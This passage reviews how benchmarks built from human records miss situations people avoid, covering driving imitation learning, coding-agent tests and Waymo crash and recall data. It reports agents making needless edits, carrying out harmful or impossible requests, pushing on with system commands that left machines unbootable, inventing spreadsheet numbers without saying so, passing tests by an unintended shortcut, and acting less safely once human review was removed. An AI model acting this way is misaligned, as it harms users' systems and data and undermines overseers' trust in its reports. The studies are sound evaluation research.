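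The result is therefore a worst-case limit, not a forecast for any particular car. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell also showed that their analysis cannot give a better limit for plain copying. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that the loss can shrink in proportion to the number of recorded journeys, but its limit on the loss also grows with the number of possible situations, which is enormous for a camera on a city street.

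### Replay scores and driving in CARLA

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well replay scores predict driving. They trained 45 networks on up to 80 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network depth and training method. The replay score was the average squared error in steering on recorded driving. In the interactive test, each network attempted 25 trips. The network steered, and the program that had produced the recordings controlled the speed. The main results come from a town and weather that were not in the training data.

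Among the half of the networks with the better replay scores, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in absolute value. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments at which the researchers had disturbed the steering, and to 0.77 when they also included images from two side cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right. The side cameras show roughly what a car would see if it had turned off course. The replay score therefore went from accounting for 15% of the variation in driving success to 59% (the squares of 0.39 and 0.77).

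Two of the networks had similar average steering errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a large, brief error in a turn, which was not apparent from the average. Changing the error formula improved the correlation somewhat. It was 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 for a score based only on whether the network steered left, right or straight on.

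### ChauffeurNet

Waymo's researchers had the same problem with much more data. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous driving by human experts, which they count as 30 million examples in their summary and about 26 million in the data description. The network received a top-down drawing of the scene instead of camera images, so it did not have to learn to recognise cars. It produced a path for the next two seconds.

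Trained by imitation alone, the network still got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it. The recordings contained no collisions, and good drivers rarely demonstrate how to get back on course.

The researchers made the missing examples themselves. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth path through the new point and back to the original destination. Some of these paths hit other cars or left the road. The researchers kept them and added training penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In the final version, they left out the human example at random half the time, and in those cases the network learned from the penalties alone.

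They tested each version in 20 simulated scenarios of each kind.

| Training | Recovered from a start off course | Hit the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 of 20 | About half |
| Imitation and disturbed paths | 10 of 20 | About half |
| Final version | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Training on the disturbed paths taught the network to recover at low speed but did not stop it from hitting the parked car, so the missing situations were only part of the problem. The numbers are small, and the 20 parked-car scenarios came from just four places and five starting speeds. Even a perfect driver might have hit the car at the highest speeds, so the final version's 2 collisions in 20 do not show how safe it was. The final version also drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

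In a replay test on 10,000 undisturbed examples, the imitation-only version had a smaller error than the final version. A developer choosing by replay score would therefore have picked the imitation-only version, even though it never recovered.

Bansal and colleagues also describe how a driver's early action can leak into a replay test. Their network received the car's recent positions as an input. In a human log, a driver who is about to stop at a stop sign has already begun to brake, so a network can learn to stop because the car is slowing down, without using the sign. It would do well in replay, where the human has always braked first, but it would never start braking by itself. The Epic sepsis model benefited from doctors' orders in much the same way. To prevent this in their network, Bansal and colleagues hid the car's earlier positions in half of the training examples.

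### Better replay tests

Distance from the human's path is a crude score, because a different path may be just as safe and a very similar one may clip a parked car. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a replay test that scores the outcome instead. The system receives real sensor recordings once and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple simulator moves the car along the path while everybody else moves as they did in the recording. The score is

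*N* × *D* × (5*T* + 5*P* + 2*C*)/12,

where *N* falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user (or to 0.5 for a fixed object), and *D* is 0 if the car leaves the road. *T* measures the safety margin to other vehicles, *P* progress and *C* comfort.

Most human driving is too uneventful to test a driving system well. A rule that kept the car's speed and direction constant scored 79% on the full dataset, compared with 91% for the human drivers. When the researchers removed the scenes that this rule handled well, its score fell to 22%. They also removed scenes in which the human scored below 80%, so that every scene had an acceptable solution and fewer had wrong labels. This makes the benchmark fairer, but it probably also removes some of the few recorded moments when a person was in trouble.

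#### Starting the car off course

In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage to NAVSIM, which became its second version. Before any test, they generate artificial camera images from places near where the human's car was after four seconds. These places are up to two metres to either side, and as far forward or back as the car could have got by accelerating or braking. The system plans again from each place, and the places closest to where its first plan would have taken it count most towards the score.

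The researchers compared the two-stage scores with scores from eight-second interactive drives by 83 planning programs in nuPlan, another simulator. The two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation in the interactive scores, the best one-stage test for 70%, and distance from the human's path for almost none. The two-stage test also needs only about 13 planning decisions per scene instead of 80.

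One check separates the effect of unfamiliar positions from that of unrealistic images. A network trained only on real images scored 62.3 on the original scenes, 61.0 on artificial images of the same views, and 44.2 on artificial images from the new positions. The artificial images therefore lowered its score by about 1 point, and the change of position lowered it by about 17 more.

However, some of the new positions are harder for any driver. The leaderboard includes a rule-based planner that has exact information about its surroundings and learned nothing from human logs. The share of scenes in which it stayed on the road fell from 98.8% to 90.6%, and the network's fell by a similar amount, from 79.5% to 70.2%. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the rule-based planner's drop, so it may not explain all of the network's.

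The second version of NAVSIM also ignores a rule violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This avoids penalising a car for crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could hide real failures.

#### How well the scores predict driving

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight systems on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, an interactive test in CARLA with 220 short routes. The systems' rankings on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.90. For distance from the recorded path, the correlation was −0.36 across seven systems, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small sample.

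The 0.90 correlation is impressive, but we can infer little about crashes from it. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions, so being slow can lower a system's score substantially. NAVSIM's progress score alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, while its collision score had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on collisions, so this score barely distinguishes them. SafeDrive had the best collision score and came third in NAVSIM, but it came fifth when it had to drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. With only eight systems, a rough 95% confidence interval for the main correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.98.

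In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of one driving system on 36 CARLA routes, which averaged 1.5 kilometres. The two formulas that had worked best for Codevilla and colleagues on ordinary recordings correlated less strongly with driving quality, at 0.22 and 0.56 instead of about 0.65. Aich and colleagues used a broader measure of driving quality, and their networks controlled speed as well as steering. NAVSIM's score also predicted driving less well than it had in nuPlan.

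The two studies need not conflict, because a correlation depends on which systems are compared. Wang and colleagues compared quite different designs. A developer deciding whether to release the next version of the same software is closer to the situation Aich and colleagues studied, and should expect a replay score to be a weaker predictor of how the system will drive.

Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to moments when the network was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times with random parts switched off and checked how much its answers varied. Using several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80. They also tried the method on small robot vehicles. On a pedestrian plaza, it was the best predictor of success, but an unweighted error predicted the overall driving score better. Because the method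 only reweights moments already in a log, it cannot account for hard moments that the log lacks.

### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

ChauffeurNet adds disturbances that researchers had to choose. In self-play, copies of one network control all the road users in a simulated scene, and the network learns from what happens. At first it drives almost at random, so it crashes, leaves the road and meets other road users doing the same. Developers could not collect these events from competent drivers.

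Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a network this way for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving. The network gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road. Such a network can learn habits that work among copies of itself but not among people, and this one drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps. The researchers therefore trained a small model to imitate a sample of human driving, and penalised the self-play network for acting differently from that model. They applied the penalty in the situations the network itself got into, many of which the human sample would not have included.

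They then tested it on 10,000 new scenes, first among recorded human traffic and then with copies of the network driving all the other vehicles.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions, recorded traffic | All collisions, copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play and human data | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Self-play and human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
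| Self-play and human data | 3 hours | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Self-play and human data | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |

Self-play with half an hour of human data led to fewer at-fault collisions than imitation with 52 days of human data. With more than half an hour of human data, the differences in the at-fault rate were within the margin of error.

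The researchers also trained networks by trial and error among recorded traffic, which doesn't react to what the network does. These networks had the lowest at-fault collision rate of all when tested in recorded traffic, 0.2% to 0.3%, but they collided in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes when copies of the same network drove the other vehicles. A test that lets the system drive freely can therefore still mislead if the other vehicles only replay recordings.

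The human data appear to have made the network drive more cautiously. With them, it kept longer gaps, gave way at junctions and took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene instead of 38. The share of its at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

On the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some of those collisions were probably unavoidable. The scenes last nine seconds, and their roads and starting positions come from Waymo's logs. Self-play therefore produces new behaviour on recorded roads, but somebody would still have to build a hazard such as a flooded underpass into the simulator.

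### What the simulators leave out

Each of these tests simplifies driving in a different way.

| Test | What reacts to the system | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | Nothing | Errors that build up beyond four seconds, traffic lights, stop signs |
| NAVSIM, second version | Other vehicles, by a simple rule | Pedestrians' reactions, positions more than two metres to the side of the human's path |
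| Bench2Drive, in CARLA | Other vehicles | Real camera images, uneven surfaces such as potholes |
| Self-play | Copies of the system | Camera and laser data, reactions of real people |

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a newer simulator, AlpaSim, that generates realistic sensor data during an interactive test, which should narrow the gap in images. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts crashes on public roads, and Cornelisse and colleagues call this an open question for their results.

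### Drifting off course and staying away

The experiments give good evidence that a system can fail in situations missing from its recordings, and that a replay test on the same recordings can hide the failure. They do not show that human caution kept those situations out. Codevilla and colleagues recorded a program that had the exact position of everything around it, drove at 35 kilometres an hour on straight roads, and did not avoid any street or weather. Replay scores still predicted driving performance poorly, because a driver that stays on course produces few examples of being off it. ChauffeurNet's developers also created some gaps in its data themselves, for instance by removing motorway driving because the network's field of view was too short for it.

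Steady driving and deliberate avoidance both violate the overlap condition, but they call for different remedies. The researchers could give ChauffeurNet a correct answer for each disturbed start because the car only had to return to the human's path, half a metre away. On a flooded road that drivers avoid, there is no human path to return to, and the right decision may have been to take another street a kilometre earlier.

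An experiment could separate the two causes. One group of drivers would choose their own routes and hours, and another would follow assigned ones on the same road network, including at times and in weather when the first group usually stays home. Researchers would then train and test the same system on each set of recordings. If the version trained on the first group's data failed more often than the other in conditions that group had avoided, and its replay score did not reflect this, the difference would measure the human filter.

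## Software-agent experiments: tests built from finished human work

Coding agents usually take interactive tests, in which they run commands and act on the results. But most developers of these tests take the tasks from work that people have finished, so their tests never include requests that people turned down.

### How SWE-bench selects its tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, the best-known test of this kind, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs or request features by opening an "issue". A programmer can respond with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it.

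The researchers collected 93,139 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the software before and after each change, and kept a pull request as a task only if everything installed and ran and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the original pull requests.

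For each task, a model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. It writes its own change without seeing the tests. To succeed, the change must pass the tests that the human fix passed, without breaking any that already worked.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks in 2024 and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. They removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests, which made the grading fairer. However, a careful engineer would ask about a vague request before touching the code, so the review probably removed some tasks that could have shown whether an agent asks.

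A pull request could drop out because it linked to no issue, came without tests or needed software that no longer installs. These reasons have little to do with caution, so the 2.5% does not measure the human filter.

### What the filters leave out

Some kinds of work cannot pass the filters, however many projects researchers search. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Missing work | Why it cannot become a task | What an agent might do |
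|---|---|---|
| A feature request that maintainers declined | No merged change resolves it | Build the feature anyway |
| A report of a bug that somebody has already fixed | It needs no further change | Edit code that works |
| A fault that maintainers left alone because other programs depend on it | Nobody merged a fix | Fix it and break those programs |
| A change that reviewers rejected as too risky | Nobody merged it | Make the same change |
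| A dangerous operation on a live system | Nobody attempted it, and it is not a change to the project's code | Carry it out |

Some human mistakes get through the filters, which don't check what happened after the merge. A change that maintainers later undid can still serve as the reference answer.

The newer test sets *SWE-Bench++* (2025), *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) and *Longtail-SWE* (2026) still start from merged pull requests linked to an issue. The first filters of *SWE-rebench V2* leave about 580,000 candidate tasks from 21,000 projects, roughly 50 times as many tasks as SWE-bench had at the same stage. The additional candidates cover more languages and projects but include no request that maintainers declined.

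SWE-bench has lost much of its standing for other reasons. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that models came to score nearly 100% on SWE-bench and its variants, possibly because the problems were in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set. Every model it checked could also reproduce the human fix or specific details of the problem text for some tasks.

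In one faulty task, the tests call a new function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude such tasks, but this one passed both their filter and the later review.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that test too and estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The company then withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which describes how the research group runs that test, is now labeled "Flawed".

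These criticisms concern unfair grading and leaked answers. Better tests and secret tasks would solve both problems, but a task set built from merged changes would still contain no declined requests.

### Different routes to the same result

Even when people have finished a task, an agent may do it differently and run into situations they never met. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared people and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance data or designing a logo. They hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task, 48 in all, and let them use any tools, including AI. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the coding agent OpenHands with each of two models.

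The researchers recorded actions and screenshots, then used a language model to group them into steps and match human steps with agent steps. They corrected the matches by hand. People and agents matched in 83.0% of broad steps, such as "clean the data" or "make the slides", and almost always took them in the same order.

At a finer level of detail, however, agents matched only 34.9% of the steps in human work that involved programming, and 7.1% in work that did not. People worked in Excel and PowerPoint, while agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos, with a 93.8% rate of program use. A tester who compared only the broad steps would therefore find plenty of overlap between the human records and the agents' work, and would miss these differences.

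The way a task is done can affect which errors occur. Someone who copies figures from a photographed bill notices when one is illegible. One agent that could not extract the data from images of bills made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble reading company reports that the user had supplied and searched the web for reports instead. Agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, but on tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time.

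An unfamiliar route is not always worse. Wang and colleagues point out that a program makes fewer slips than a person when processing 10,000 entries. They did not find that people avoided programming out of caution, and many of the freelancers may have preferred a spreadsheet. The study is therefore evidence of missing overlap but not of the human filter. With three people per task, it gives only a rough idea of how much human routes vary. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap in success rates.

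*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent made the program six times faster by recreating the benchmark's predictable values when they were needed instead of storing them, an approach few programmers would consider. The program still passed every correctness test. The requirements did not state that the store had to keep the values it received, because this had seemed too obvious to write down.

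### A coding test in which the right answer is to change nothing

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) created FixedBench, a test made of tasks that SWE-bench's filters would exclude. They took 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the human fix, and then gave agents the original bug report. The agents could add tests or comments but should have left the working code alone.

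Across five models, agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of tasks. Results for two of the models show that the instructions made a large difference.

| Instruction | Needless changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Needless changes, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
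| Reproduce the bug first, and change nothing if it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Gloaguen and colleagues also tried the last instruction on 150 tasks to which they had applied a faulty fix, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Adding the instruction raised these rates to 81.3% and 93.6%. It made the agents more passive whether or not the bug had been fixed, but no better at telling a working fix from a broken one. A developer who tested only on fully fixed bugs would have missed this.

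The main grader is a script that removes tests, comments and documentation from the agent's change and checks whether anything is left. It is consistent but strict, because it counts an edit that does nothing the same as one that breaks the program.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents act too readily because most of their training tasks require a change. If they are right, building tasks from finished work affects what agents learn as well as how developers test them. The experiment did not vary the training, so it does not test this explanation.

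### BLIND-ACT: requests that a careful person would question

A needless edit may only add clutter, but other tasks can do more damage. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, wrote 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, and ran them on virtual machines. The test, BLIND-ACT, has 30 tasks of each of three types:

- A request sounds harmless but is harmful in context. For example, the user asks the agent to post the contents of a file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat.
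- A request is ambiguous. The user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts, and agents that guess from the names end up deleting all the files.
- A request contradicts itself or is impossible. The user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, or to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk.

Another model, o4-mini, read the record of each run. It judged whether the agent had set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it had succeeded. The table shows five of the nine models.

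| Model | Set out to do it | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Llama-3.2-11B did the least damage of the nine, but only because it was bad at operating a computer. A test that counted only harm would have ranked it safest. When agents failed to create the impossible partition through the graphical interface, some kept trying with system commands, which sometimes left the machine unable to start.

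Instructions helped here too. When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to pause and reflect before each step, GPT-4.1 set out to do the undesirable thing in 44.4% of tasks, down from 84.4%, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 21.1%, down from 63.3%.

To check the grading, three of the researchers labelled 48 runs by GPT-4.1. The judge agreed with their majority label 93.75% of the time. It flagged every run in which they thought the agent had set out to do the undesirable thing, but about one in 11 of its flags was wrong. If that share of wrong flags held for all nine models, the true average would be about 73% instead of 80.8%.

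The choice of tasks matters more than the grading, because the average is a rate for tasks that the researchers refined in pilot runs to provoke this behaviour reliably. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier.

### AURA-Eval: when no safe way exists

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on controlled variations of a situation. They began with 157 records of agents using tools, in which the danger arises from ordinary use, not an attack. They cut each record off at the point where the agent has to decide, and language models wrote variants that changed one feature at a time. In one record, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight while video-editing software is running. A variant replaces that software with an intensive-care monitor. The final set had 1,249 items, and 20 models each wrote the next thought and action.

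In some items, the agent can do what the user asked without causing harm. In others, the agent can't, so it should stop, ask or suggest something else. The table gives the range of unsafe actions for two groups of models. "Frontier" means recent models in the leading tier.

| Group | A safe way exists | No safe way exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general models with downloadable weights | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

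All 20 models did worse when no safe way existed, and this was also true within the 408 closely matched pairs. SWE-bench is built from finished work, so every task has at least one acceptable solution, the one that maintainers merged. A safety test built the same way would contain only situations where a safe way exists, and by these figures it would miss most of the unsafe actions.

#### Removing the person who checks

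One set of variants removed the opportunity to review an action before it took effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original, 45 (52.3%) became unsafe. When the variant increased the number of people or things affected, only 14 of 78 (17.9%) became unsafe. Some cases would change by chance if a model answered again, but the gap between these rates suggests that chance is unlikely to explain most of the effect of removing review.

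A case can become unsafe even if the model's behaviour stays the same, because a command that a confirmation prompt would have caught may do harm if it runs at once. In other cases the behaviour did change. Some models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but sent it once the user had approved this in advance and was no longer available. Shang and colleagues count this as unsafe, although some people would say the user's approval made it acceptable. In both kinds of case, results collected while somebody reviews an agent's actions may not hold once the reviewer is gone, which is also the problem with the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot.

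#### How reliable the grading is

A panel of three models graded the actions by majority vote. In a check on 84 actions, a similar panel of five matched the human safety label 78.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% agreement among the human labelers. The sample was chosen to include cases that had split the panel. When all five models agreed, they matched the human label 97.4% of the time.

The panel must have made mistakes less often in the full results, at least for safe actions. If it had labelled a fifth of all safe actions as unsafe, no model could have scored 5% to 7%. The grading is therefore accurate enough to support the large gap between the two kinds of situation, but not to rank models that differ by a few points.

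### Recognising a danger and avoiding it

Unlike a network trained on driving logs, a language model is trained on manuals, accident reports and forum posts in which people explain what not to do. Operating records may contain no examples of a dangerous command, but warnings against it are common online, so a model might learn people's caution without seeing the situation they avoided.

This objection has some merit. Even when there was no safe way to do the task, frontier models in AURA-Eval avoided unsafe actions in 60% to 73% of cases, and their most common response was to suggest an alternative. But a warning helps only if the model recognizes that it applies to the current case and then acts on it, and the model can fail at either step.

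Shang and colleagues found that the most common path to an unsafe action began with reasoning that did not recognise the risk. FixedBench allows a rough estimate of how much recognition matters. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged in 68% of runs that the bug was already fixed. The published percentages imply that it left the code alone in about 87% of those runs, compared with about 19% of the others.

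When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Sonnet 4.6 reported in 79.5% of runs that the bug was gone but left the code alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it changed code it had just described as fixed. When the instruction also allowed it to change nothing, it recognised the fix about as often (81.0%) but left the code alone in 80.5% of runs. The main difference was that it more often left the code alone after finding that the bug was gone.

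These recognition figures come from another model, GPT-5.4, which labeled the runs by reading the agent's commands and their output. In a check on 50 runs, 80.5% of its labels matched those of human readers, and it found 75.0% of the labels the readers had assigned. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the same model labeled the runs under both instructions, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

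Shayegani and colleagues give two examples of the same gap. In one, o4-mini wrote that opening files to every user was insecure and that a narrower setting was safer, then typed the insecure command anyway. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 described the 20,000-gigabyte partition as unsafe and unrealistic but went ahead because the user had asked for it. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

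In AURA-Eval, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, acted unsafely about half the time even when its reasoning had spelled out the harm that would follow. Frontier models generally acted more safely once they had judged something to be a risk, so the gap between recognising a risk and acting on it may be narrower in stronger models. These results are the least reliable in the study, because the judges agreed with people on recognition only 68.2% of the time. Shang and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar findings. Tang and colleagues (2025) distinguish between knowing about a risk in general, spotting it in a particular case and acting on it. PrivacyLens found that models that recognise a privacy norm may still break it when they act.

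Some warnings are never written down. Krentsel and colleagues argue that agents often lack the knowledge of a field or an organisation that experienced developers use to fill gaps in their instructions. For example, everybody on a team may know not to restart a certain server during the month-end payroll run. Because nobody restarts it then, the records contain no failure, and nobody has needed to write a warning. The argument is plausible, but it is based on cases and earlier theory, not on an experiment that measured how much such knowledge matters.

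### From conduct to a failure rate

FixedBench, BLIND-ACT and AURA-Eval measure how agents behave in situations that researchers invented or altered. Because they do not measure how often such situations arise in real work, their results cannot give a failure rate for an agent in service.

Stale bug reports, which describe bugs already fixed, are the one case with some evidence of how often an agent would encounter it. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of all bug reports, although some duplicates concern bugs that are still unfixed. Suppose an agent makes a needless change for 35% of the reports whose bug is gone. It would make 35 needless changes per 1,000 reports if such reports were 10% of its work, and 3.5 if they were 1%.

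These studies give no comparable figure for contradictory requests, misleading scripts or unsupervised transfers of customer data. Real events such as database deletions show that agents meet dangerous situations at work, but to estimate how often, a developer would also have to count the tasks that went well.

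## Driverless cars in service: crash rates and entries into closed or flooded roads

Robotaxi operators know how far their cars drive, so they can calculate the kind of failure rate that tests of software agents cannot provide. On its safety page, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, using the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

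| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as bars on charts, so the intervals in the table are rough equivalents. They are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes implied by the published figures (about 3, 183 and 80), assuming the human rate is exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it depends on three crashes. Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. Scanlon and colleagues give a national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, which would mean only about three deaths over that distance.

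The improvement also varies by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they had 15. Front-to-rear collisions fell less, from an expected 169 to 88, so they now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes.

### Who made the comparison, and its limits

Waymo's own researchers made this comparison using crash reports that NHTSA requires from every operator. They publish a list of the crashes so that others can repeat the work.

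*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage, which was about 50 million driverless miles with 64 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026). With 64 crashes, the uncertainty interval is roughly 60% to 76% fewer crashes.

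Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) cautions that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

Waymo's cars are newer than most, but this explains little of why they have fewer insurance claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than among human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer.

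Unreported crashes matter more. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for this. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably favours the human drivers in those comparisons.

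The comparison omits some failures. To match police data, Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, so it would not count a collision between two drivers swerving around a stopped robotaxi. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmark also excludes freeways (motorways), where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026.

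### A flooded road

American manufacturers that recall vehicles must file a Part 573 report with NHTSA describing the defect and the remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software or a new restriction. Waymo can apply it to the whole fleet because it owns the cars.

Waymo described one such defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. Waymo restricted its service the same day. It recalled 3,791 vehicles because any of them might slow down but not stop at a flood on a higher-speed road.

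An event like this is evidence of the human filter if people usually avoid the situation and the resulting lack of examples contributed to the failure. In its filings, Waymo does not discuss training or test data or attribute any failure to missing human examples. It left the space for a cause blank in the flood filing.

The software detected the water as a possible danger, but the car only slowed down when it should have stopped. This weakens the case that a gap in human driving data caused the failure. A shortage of flood images would be a more natural explanation if the software had mistaken the flood for wet tarmac. The gap could still be part of the reason, because records of human driving seldom show what happens when a car enters deep water on a fast road, and so contain little evidence that slowing down is not enough. But an engineer could also have set the stopping rule badly, however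 much data was available.

People also drive into floodwater, often enough that the US National Weather Service runs a campaign, Turn Around Don't Drown, to dissuade them. To compare human drivers with Waymo, a researcher would need to know what share of the time each drives into deep water on encountering it, and the filing gives neither figure.

Mileage is a poor basis for comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter flooded roads. Waymo's fleet had covered over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, according to Quartz. One person driving 12,000 miles a year would take about 18,000 years to cover that distance, and people may well enter floods more than once in that much driving. However, the recall filing covers only the event that prompted the recall, and Waymo already kept its cars off the road in some bad weather, which would have reduced the number of floods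 they encountered.

Heavy rain caused trouble again on 18 November. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register based on press reports, describes one car blocking a flooded junction in San Francisco and another disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, much as many drivers stay at home, and it paused the service at around 11 am. It is unclear whether the two cars drove into standing water, as in the April event, or whether the water rose around them.

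### Closed freeway lanes

The entries into roadworks better fit the pattern of failures in situations that human drivers avoid. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

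Waymo said its cars entered freeway construction zones because the software failed to recognise the zones, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one such entry in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. His car sped up among the signs and lights, and police chased it.

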